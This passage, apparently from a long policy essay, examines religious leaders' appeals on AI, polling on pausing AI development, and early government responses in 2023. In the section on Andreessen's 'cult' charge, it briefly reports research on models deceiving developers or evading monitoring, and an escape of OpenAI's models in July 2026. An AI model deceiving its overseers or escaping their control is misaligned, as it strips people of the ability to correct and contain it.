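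That audience is large but badly placed for a treaty on frontier AI, which depends above all on the United States and China. The Chinese Communist Party forbids its members to hold religious beliefs, and most Chinese people say they have none. A papal appeal has more influence in Brazil or the Philippines, but neither country trains frontier models.

The Vatican has a better claim to bringing rivals together. From 1979 its envoys mediated between Argentina and Chile, which had nearly gone to war over islands in the Beagle Channel, and the two signed a treaty in 1984. It helped that both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic. On AI, the Vatican has so far brought together scientists and executives. Its officials talk with technology leaders in the Minerva Dialogues, and in July 2026 a Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war met at Castel Gandolfo in response to Pope Leo's encyclical,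 according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026). Getting American and Chinese officials to negotiate limits on AI would be far harder.

### Mobilising voters and making law

In a democracy, elected bodies decide how to weigh one group's interests against another's. The President's Commission took this view of its own work, writing in a footnote that elected officials should ultimately balance values and interests. A religious leader who claimed a right to settle the pace of AI would be asking voters to give up their right to decide it through the officials they elect.

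Most religious leaders have claimed only the ordinary right to persuade legislators, who are free to ignore them. Black churches organised much of the American civil rights movement, and Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Protestant churches also organised much of the campaign for Prohibition, which the country adopted in 1919 and repealed fourteen years later. Churches can mobilise people, but their success in doing so is not evidence that a policy is wise.

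When religious leaders say they represent their members, others can check the claim. Delegates voted for the Southern Baptist resolution on AI in 2023. A pope speaks without such a vote, and ordinary Catholics may disagree with him. Polls are a better guide to what believers want than their leaders' statements.

### The charge that fear of AI is a religion

Noonan called developing AI "biting the apple", after the forbidden fruit in Genesis, and thought its creators wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to be God. This language conveys alarm but doesn't specify what might go wrong or how likely it is. New Ideal's *If Creating AI Is 'Playing God,' Make the Most of It*, a reply published by the secular Ayn Rand Institute, argues that this attitude is archaic and gives no rational grounds for pessimism, and expresses more worry about hackers.

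The phrase "playing God" also causes trouble for believers. Hopkins, in *Protecting God from Science and Technology*, argued that religious criticism of cloning and genetic engineering can backfire when it treats technology as a revolt against God, because believers who fear that scientists might take God's place concede that someone could. Similarly, the President's Commission noted in 1982 that some religious thinkers would consider it hubris even to believe that humans can interfere with the laws of nature.

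In *AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) criticized AI researchers in religious terms. He wrote that worry about AI risk had become a cult, and compared it with earlier Western movements that expected the end of the world. He complained that its members offered no testable hypothesis, and feared that people who expect an apocalypse can justify almost anything to prevent it.

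That last fear was reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written just over two months earlier that states should be willing to bomb a data centre even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. If he was wrong about the danger, following his advice could itself have caused a catastrophe.

But a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Whether AI could escape control depends on how the systems behave, not on the habits of the people who worry about it. The demand for a testable hypothesis was fair in 2023, and researchers have since tested parts of the worry, for example by checking whether models deceive their developers or evade monitoring. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 weakened Andreessen's own claim that people control AI "like any other technology". The escape came nowhere near causing extinction, but few other technologies do anything like it.

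The comparison with religion also applies to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *Building God, Fearing Doom*, Woodward (2026) introduces a Religion News Service podcast on the "theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, where some people hope AI will extend life and even overcome death. Andreessen promised that AI would save the world, so if religious language discredits the pessimists, it also discredits him.

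Religious leaders do not necessarily make people more apocalyptic. The larger churches have centuries of experience with members who announce the end of the world, and mostly discourage such announcements. When the heads of the AI companies raised the alarm in September 2026, Pope Leo said he was not in panic mode.

### The 1980 letter on genetic engineering

Three earlier American cases are a guide to what religious leaders can achieve. In June 1980, four days after the Supreme Court allowed a living bacterium to be patented, the leaders of the United States Catholic Conference, the Synagogue Council of America and the National Council of Churches wrote jointly about genetic engineering. They warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" and asked who would control the experiments and who would bear any harm. They thought that no agency was exercising adequate control and, without asking for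 a halt, wanted President Carter to find a way for a broad range of people to consider the matter and advise the government.

At the request of Carter's science adviser, the President's Commission took up the subject that September. It agreed that the religious leaders' concern about government oversight was well founded, because no single agency was responsible for the field and the committee meant to coordinate the agencies offered no continuing leadership.

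Commission staff then asked the three organisations to explain what was distinctively theological about their worry. The scholars the organisations chose said that humans are co-creators with God and have a duty to use their powers for human benefit and are responsible for the results. They did not call gene splicing wrong in itself. The commission found that secular critics had raised essentially the same concerns. In *Splicing Life*, published in November 1982, it judged fears of a Frankenstein's monster exaggerated but advised especially close scrutiny of any change that patients would pass on to their children. It also recommended a broad oversight body that scientists would not dominate, with religious leaders among the participants.

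The government adopted part of this advice. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021), an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, agreed in 1983 to help the agency respond to the report. The committee set up a working group of fifteen people to review gene therapy: four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two experts in public policy. One of the ethicists taught religious studies, but no member represented a religious body.

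The leaders got the public inquiry they wanted, then largely lost their place in it. The sociologist John Evans thinks this happened throughout the debate on genetics. In The Christian Century's summary of his argument, professional bioethicists on government commissions gave scientists "cover" from theologians, who had asked what the research was for. The commissions mostly debated its means. Evans thinks this also shut out the public, because its elected representatives were no longer debating the issue. In *Playing God?*, the Louisville Institute's summary of his early findings, he reports that some secular arguments lost ground too, including those from duty. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, reviewing the resulting book, called it excellent but imperfect.

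Evans's account fits the make-up of the working group well, but it fits *Splicing Life* less well because the commission did discuss purposes, including whether people should use genetics to enhance healthy children. One of the commission's eleven members, Seymour Siegel, taught at a rabbinical seminary. The main lesson for AI is that religious leaders who ask for an inquiry should also ask who will sit on the permanent body that follows it.

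### The 1983 resolution against altering human heredity

In June 1983 a second group of religious leaders asked Congress to ban genetic engineering of human germline cells, the eggs and sperm that carry genes to the next generation. The activist Jeremy Rifkin wrote their resolution and organised the coalition, which ranged from Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning group Sojourners, according to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite Against Genetic Engineering*.

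Members of the coalition disagreed about gene engineering. Hilts (1983), in *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*, interviewed some of them. James Draper, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, said "we just shouldn't do it". But Falwell's spokesman had no objection to using it to cure disease, and neither did Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, who led an international body of conservative rabbis. Bishop John Allin of the Episcopal Church saw the resolution as a way to start a discussion. Signatories of the 2023 pause letter later described their letter in much the same way.

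Scientists and ethicists attacked the text. Alexander Capron, who had directed the staff of the President's Commission, called it "misguided and irresponsible" and worried that someone had misled the clergy into lending their prestige to an alarm. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, accused the clergy of ignoring the children who would suffer from inherited diseases. He said he generally agreed with them on technical grounds, but he objected to an absolute ban and preferred a commission to watch the science.

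Congress did not pass the ban that year, but the NIH later adopted a similar restriction. At a meeting of the NIH working group in April 1985, three members drafted a statement on germline changes during their lunch break. One of them, Capron, had called the clergy's resolution irresponsible two years earlier. The edited statement said that the committee would "not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations". Walters and colleagues found that this policy lasted until 2019.

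The working group wanted to protect ordinary gene therapy, which affects only the patient, by clearly separating it from heritable changes. Rifkin and the clergy had helped to make that separation urgent, but *Splicing Life* had drawn the same distinction seven months before their resolution. The NIH policy was narrower than a ban. It did not prohibit privately funded work, and the words "at present" left room to change it. In 2016 Congress went further and began to forbid the Food and Drug Administration to accept applications to produce heritable genetic changes in humans. Walters and colleagues consider this an effective ban on using such techniques for reproduction.

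Rifkin had warned that there was "no logical place to stop" between curing diabetes and correcting left-handedness. In July 2026 Father Michael Baggot, a Catholic bioethicist, told the Council on Foreign Relations that companies were using AI to rank embryos by their likely health, height and intelligence. The old resolution would not have covered this practice, because the companies select embryos without altering them.

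The resolution supports arguments both for and against religious leadership on AI. The religious leaders' broad instinct about heredity became policy for more than three decades. But an activist wrote the text, some of its backers wanted exceptions it did not contain, and critics could use both facts against them. The National Council of Churches seems to have learned from this. In a statement on genetic engineering three years later, it wanted Christians to base their opinions on scientific data as well as theology (National Council of Churches, 1986).

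### The bishops' letter on nuclear weapons

On 3 May 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States approved *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter on nuclear war, by 238 votes to 9. They condemned attacks on civilians and saw no situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first. They accepted nuclear deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament, and called for verifiable agreements between the superpowers to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Of the three cases, this is the closest parallel to a treaty on frontier AI.

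The bishops prepared far more carefully than the signatories of the germline resolution. A committee under Joseph Bernardin, then archbishop of Chicago, worked for more than two years and published drafts for criticism. Its members included a former navy chaplain and a leading Catholic peace campaigner. It heard from defence officials, including Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger.

The bishops also told readers how much authority each part of the letter carried. Principles such as the protection of civilians had the full authority of church teaching, while applications of those principles, including the rejection of first use of nuclear weapons, depended on circumstances and on judgements about which people of good will could differ. A Catholic could therefore reject the bishops' view of nuclear strategy without rejecting their moral teaching. Few religious statements on AI separate principle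 from technical judgement so clearly.

The letter had mixed results. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a negotiated freeze the day after the bishops' vote, but the freeze campaign was already a mass movement. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn, and the United States began to deploy new missiles in Europe in November. The letter had a clearer effect on Catholic opinion. The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley later reported that the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from about a third to more than half within a year, while Protestants' views barely changed. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, though a new Soviet leader had much more to do with that than the American bishops did.

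The bishops didn't have to establish that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because two had already destroyed cities. They could go straight to whether using them was ever justified. A similar letter on AI would have to rely on forecasts that experts dispute, so it would be even more important to label which of its claims were moral and which were technical.

### Companies and faith leaders in 2026

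By 2026 AI companies were seeking out religious leaders. In the spring, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, organised it and planned others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who became a British politician, is a partner in the project. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "regulation can't keep up with this", and she hoped for norms that companies would abide by. Such norms would have the same weakness as the Rome Call, because companies could drop them whenever they wished.

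Anthropic has gone further than most companies in seeking outside moral guidance. Its co-founder Chris Olah said at the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical that the moral questions around AI "are not questions a lab can answer". *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that the company says it has consulted scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It wanted to learn how they think good character forms, without tying its model Claude to any one tradition.

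Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, went to one of these meetings. Anthropic's staff first explained their models in plain language, and the Christian guests then responded. Sullivan found the company's engagement with religion more rigorous than what she had seen at other technology companies, and called the meetings "pretty nerdy", which she meant as praise. She is well informed, but as a guest she could judge the conversation far better than its effect on the product.

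Altman described a different aim for OpenAI in 2025, when he said ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. But an average can be a view that nobody holds. The Skverer court forbids any use of AI, while other believers use it freely, and the midpoint of moderate use would satisfy neither. The weights are also hard to choose. Jews make up about 0.2 percent of the world's population, so if every person counted equally, the distinctive parts of Jewish ethics would almost vanish. If every religion counted equally, someone would have to decide what counts as a religion.

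Scholars of religion doubt that companies can extract moral principles from traditions in this way. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that treating religion as a rule book suits faiths built around scripture, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and distorts others. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of "world religions", said that Buddhists and Hindus did not see their practices as clearly bounded religions until European scholars arrived. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, feared that AI "throws it all together, mixes it all up". He argued that a living tradition absorbs outside ideas slowly and keeps its character as it does.

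These criticisms are stronger against attempts to program morality from a merged list of principles than against consultation itself. Engineers who have heard a Sikh and a Baptist disagree may at least notice that not everyone shares their assumptions.

A more practical worry is that religious leaders lend the companies respectability and get little in return. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with American faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach, along with earnest questioning by some staff. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the outreach a distraction at best. She thought companies had looked for universal ethical principles, found that none existed, and turned to religion to deal with the ambiguity. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the companies disclose little about what they do with the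 advice.

Religious leaders could make this easier to judge by setting terms before they attend. They could ask a company to publish the advice it receives and what it changed as a result, and insist on being free to criticise it afterwards. They could also ask to discuss how fast the company is developing AI. Sullivan said her meeting covered every kind of moral question AI raises, but neither of her examples concerned the speed of development. One was whether humans have souls, and the other was whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute Timnit Gebru founded, objected that people discussing how to make AI ethical assume companies will build it, and said "we need to question whether we want to be building these things at all."

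## What the public wanted

Within five days of the pause letter becoming news, YouGov had asked 20,810 Americans about a pause, and most were in favour. Campaigners have cited such results ever since as proof of public support. But "support" can mean agreeing with a proposal when a pollster describes it, caring enough about it to vote or protest, or accepting its drawbacks. Someone who has hardly thought about AI can tick "somewhat support" in a few seconds, then forget the subject by the next election or object once the drawbacks affect them.

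### Asking about six months

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked what they thought of "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, 41 percent strongly and 28 percent somewhat. Thirteen percent opposed it, and the rest were unsure.

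The question described the fears of people who wanted a pause but gave no reason against one. From 7 to 11 April, YouGov randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question to test whether the wording mattered.

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The pause alone, with no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| The original, with the technology leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% |
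| The original plus the critics' reply that AI would bring great benefits | 60% | 20% |

About 333 people saw each version. With groups that small, and support near 60 percent, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 0.074,

or about 7 percentage points. The 4 points between the first two versions therefore don't show that mentioning the signatories had any effect, though it may have had a small one.

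It is harder to explain why the original wording got 69 percent on 3 April and 61 percent a few days later. In the first poll, YouGov had just asked people whether AI would overtake human intelligence, which may have made them more wary. The two samples also differed slightly, and the letter was more recent news on 3 April.

Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 adults, telling them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Support fell to 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral description might explain the drop. The answer options may have mattered as much, because they included a neutral choice, which 20 percent picked.

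Other polls measured concern about AI, not support for a pause. In May 2023, an Ipsos poll for Reuters found that 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, while 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. The Center for AI Safety cited the 61 percent in its press release. Reuters' headline, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), overstated the finding by leaving out "could". That August, Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

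People also readily express fears of this kind. In YouGov's second April poll, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 66 percent for nuclear weapons and 25 percent for an alien invasion.

### The choices on offer

In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that advocates stricter rules. Seventy-two percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, a review of that year's surveys, lists a poll by the company Public First in which only 33 percent favoured slowing down.

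The two polls apparently offered different choices. The institute reported only the shares who wanted slower development (72 percent) and faster development (8 percent), while Public First also let people say that development should continue at about the same pace. Thirty-nine percent chose that option, 33 percent wanted a slower pace and 11 percent wanted a faster one. Among Americans who wanted a change of speed, 90 percent in the institute's poll and 75 percent in Public First's wanted a slower pace, but supporters of a slower pace were a minority of all respondents in Public First's poll.

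The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, which also offered a middle answer, had results between the two. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow.

Few pollsters distinguished a pause that companies adopt from a moratorium that governments impose. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 49 percent supported a "legally enforced" pause on advanced research and 25 percent opposed it. Support was higher in a YouGov poll that did not say who would enforce the pause, although the two questions also differed in other ways.

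The AI Policy Institute demonstrated this even more clearly in June 2026, when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and had them choose between two approaches at a time.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
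| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

As a group, these voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 45 points, and a ban to no regulation by 46. Campaigners for and against a ban can therefore each truthfully cite a large margin, depending on which alternative they compare it with. When a poll offers only a drastic proposal or doing nothing, strong support for the proposal may not mean that it is voters' first choice.

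### Slowing AI and banning it

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for slowing and for banning separately. It used ratings that 1,099 American adults gave to statements from May to July 2023, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree).

Government regulation that slows AI development scored 4.90 on average, and public campaigns to slow it scored 4.88. A ban on developing AI smarter than humans scored 4.66, and a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI scored 4.64. The average respondent leaned towards each measure by less than one point out of a possible three.

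The bans did nearly as well as the slowdown, which is surprising because a worldwide ban on large data centres is far more drastic. Perhaps people wanted both. But some people agree with whatever statement they read, and the survey allows a rough check for this because respondents also rated the statement "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". Support for such regulation averaged 4.90, so perfectly consistent respondents would have averaged 8 − 4.90 = 3.10 for opposing it. The actual average was 3.40, which shows some inconsistency, but not enough to account for the whole result. Respondents also had to judge each ban by itself, whereas the voters of 2026 could choose mandatory standards instead, and most did.

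Fear of AI predicted support better than anything else in the study. Bullock and colleagues measured it with a scale of four statements about harm, including one about extinction. After controlling for age, politics, trust and several other factors, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale were about half a standard deviation higher in support for slowing AI, and slightly more than that in support for bans. The statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction scored 3.86, slightly on the side of disagreement, while harm to future generations scored 5.07, so a broader worry than extinction probably motivated most supporters.

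### The polls of 2025 and 2026

In more recent polls, most respondents favor caution even when they can answer that the pace of AI is about right. In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

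The best poll from late 2026 is by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. No campaign group sponsored it, and NORC recruits its panel by random selection instead of letting volunteers join. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Of these, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points and reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought the pace too quick.

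The headline figure is almost identical to February's, even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace two weeks before these interviews. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the later poll gave an answer. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 63 / 84 = 75 percent. A majority already agreed with the company leaders in February, and nothing in the two polls suggests that their endorsement changed many minds.

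People who say AI is developing "too fast" may be worried about something other than frontier training. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running day and night. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would not help him, because it exempts specialised systems such as those in self-driving vehicles.

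Poll results again depend on which policy the pollsters name. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there were guardrails and to ban superintelligence completely. Both can be true if people think a pause is temporary and superintelligence is different from the AI they use.

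Support for regulation in general is broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults, found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation. Roussel and colleagues cite the institute's polling as showing that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute published its survey three days before it called for a prohibition, so it had reason to want these results. Still, 64 percent opposition is far from the "strong public buy-in" that the institute wanted before anyone developed superintelligence.

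### Seven countries and a treaty

Almost all of these polls are American, but a treaty needs other countries too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Nearly everyone likes safety, so simply asking about it reveals little. Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented policies that differ in several features. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, with rules written by governments or technology firms and applied nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so if safety proposals won more often,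 it was because they promised safety.

They did win more often, by 12 percentage points, or about 56 percent of the time against 44. That understates the preference. In about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and one of two safety proposals must win half the time on average. If *x* is the share that safety won when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *x* = 0.56,

which gives an *x* of about 0.6. When people actually had to choose between safety and innovation, roughly six in ten choices went to safety and four in ten to innovation. This is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than most polls suggest.

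People also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each. The preference for international rules came from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents leaned toward safety, as people did elsewhere, but the preference was too small to rule out chance.

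This is awkward for a treaty on frontier AI, which would need both China and the United States. Of the five countries whose people favoured international rules, only the United Kingdom hosts one of the leading laboratories. But Americans did not oppose international rules, and their preference for safety was among the strongest. An American president who signed a treaty could expect little credit for cooperating with other countries, but might get a lot of credit for making people safer. The Chinese government does not need to win elections, so public opinion there would constrain it less, though it could use that opinion as a reason to refuse a treaty.

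The experiment is a limited guide to public support for such a treaty. None of the proposals concerned the pace of development or the size of training runs. "International" referred to the level at which rules would be set, and people might answer differently about foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, although Lundgren and Tallberg got much the same results after excluding this group.

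Highly educated respondents with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Most senior officials and legislators come from that group, which may help to explain why governments have done less than the public seems to want.

### Whom people trust with AI

Americans want the government to act but have little confidence in the people who run it. In the September 2026 poll, 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters also found little agreement on who should regulate AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

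In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Bullock and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in various parts of the AI system from 1 to 7. Companies scored 3.42 and governments 3.09, both below the midpoint of 4.

In Bullock and colleagues' raw data, people who trusted the government were, if anything, less keen on slowing AI, because they tended to trust companies and the technology as well. Among people with similar trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing and banning AI.

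There is much less polling on religious leaders, because these pollsters concentrated on politicians and companies. Gallup's yearly ratings of professions give a general idea of how Americans see clergy. In 2023, 32 percent rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high, compared with 12 percent for business executives and 60 percent for engineers, whose moral judgement Peggy Noonan strongly doubted. Gallup did not ask about AI, and people who think a pastor is honest may not want his advice on it.

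Evidence on how believers differ from other people is also thin. In the 2023 Reuters poll, 32 percent of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 24 percent of other Christians. Both groups are religious, so these figures don't show how believers differ from people without a religion. Politics may explain part of the gap, since Trump voters were more worried than Biden voters in the same poll, and white evangelicals mostly vote Republican.

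### What people would give up

A few pollsters have mentioned a drawback of slowing down. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

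The polls described only vaguely what these majorities were agreeing to give up. "Breakthroughs" could mean a cancer drug or a better video filter. Axios also told respondents that choosing speed meant accepting "mistakes", but didn't tell them that slowness could go wrong too. A stricter test would put a figure on the loss, such as a lower return on a pension fund or a two-year wait for a particular treatment, and measure how many people still agreed.

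What people thought the government should prioritize in September 2026 offers some indirect evidence. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. So fewer people worried about the two losses that opponents of a slowdown mention most often than about losing control of AI. But most people also considered economic growth highly important, and a slowdown might reduce it. According to CBS News, Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, so many presumably expect to keep the benefits.

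### Voters and protesters

In 2023 very few Americans cared enough about AI for it to decide their vote. AI Impacts found that less than 1 percent of people named it as the most important political issue, and the AI Policy Institute admitted when it launched its campaign that AI was less salient than other issues. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72 percent said only a little or not at all, though half of the same sample supported a pause.

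Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, tried to turn this agreement into action. In May 2023 he put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht. He wanted binding treaties, an agency like the IAEA, and a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. PauseAI held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and Politico put the turnout at five. In November its members protested outside the Bletchley summit.

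The movement spread to new countries faster than it gained supporters. In May 2024, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries before the next AI summit, in Seoul. In June 2025, about sixty of its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office. By contrast, roughly 180 million American adults had supported a pause in April 2023, if YouGov's first poll was right.

Most people never march, even for causes they care about, so elections are a fairer test of public concern than street protests. By October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders reported, the data centres behind AI had become prominent in major political races. A voter may oppose a data centre because of its noise or the price of electricity, without having a view on how fast OpenAI should train its next model. But candidates who had never needed a position on AI now had to explain one to voters who might base their choice on it.

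## How politicians and governments answered

No government has ordered a pause in frontier AI since 2023, and no group of states has agreed to one. Officials did respond to the warnings, but their responses asked very different things of AI developers. From the mildest to the strictest, a government can:

1. acknowledge a risk, which obliges nobody to do anything
2. hold a meeting about it
3. require developers to report what they are building, while letting them build it
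4. obtain voluntary pledges, which developers can break without breaking the law
5. pass binding rules on how companies sell and use AI
6. set a binding limit on pace, such as a moratorium, a rate limit or a compute ceiling

Reporting requirements and pledges could be ranked in either order, because a pledge is usually more demanding but only a reporting requirement is legally binding. The signatories of the pause letter and the treaty letter wanted a limit on the pace of AI development.

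### Brussels and Washington, spring 2023

Twelve members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter within a month in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). All were working on the European Union's AI law, and their parties ranged from the Greens to the conservatives. They shared some of the letter's concerns, rejected its "more alarmist statements" and agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, but did not propose a pause. Fox News reported that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the work on the law, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist".

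They were in a position to write rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and they promised to do so. They also asked for a global summit and urged other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint.

The AI Act's rules for foundation models nearly failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough, and President Emmanuel Macron complained the next month that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. But the Act that took effect in August 2024 does include the rules. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The imaginary cluster of ten thousand chips described earlier would reach that figure in about 116 days.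 Miotti and Wasil had wanted to forbid runs a tenth as large. The Commission can make a company withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it cannot cap the size of a training run.

American legislators were further from regulating AI. By late May 2023 the Biden administration had said it would seek public comments on possible rules, and Senator Chuck Schumer had released a general framework, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments* (Prakash, 2023). At a Senate hearing on 16 May, which committed nobody to anything, two Democrats rejected a pause. Cory Booker said that no body existed to enforce one, and Richard Blumenthal said "the world won't wait", because America's adversaries were moving ahead.

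Booker's reason is odd coming from a senator, because Congress could create a body to enforce a pause on American companies. Altman had just suggested a licensing agency to the same committee. But Congress can't enforce a pause in China, so Blumenthal's objection is more serious. Blumenthal did support regulation, and that September he and Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Congress never enacted the plan.

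### Guterres, the pledges and the executive order

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. On 18 July Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which produced no resolution. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said at the meeting that people must be able to halt AI at critical moments, which is closer to the idea of a pause than anything the American senators had said.

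Three days later seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary pledges at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of these pledges applied only to models more powerful than the best already released, such as GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute had wanted developers to stop at almost the same point, whereas Biden's officials wanted them to run tests.

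Biden's executive order of 30 October went further by using a defence production law to make reporting compulsory. Developers had to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model and what their safety tests found. They also had to report very large computing clusters. The ten thousand imaginary chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, and no developer was known to have completed a run that large. The order did not limit the size of the models that companies could train.

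China already had binding rules. Since August 2023 its regulators had required companies that offer generative AI to the public to control what it produces and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment. Those rules exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they don't limit training either.

### What countries promised at Bletchley

In a speech on 26 October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how legislators could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The Future of Life Institute had given the same lack of understanding as its reason for calling for a pause in AI development.

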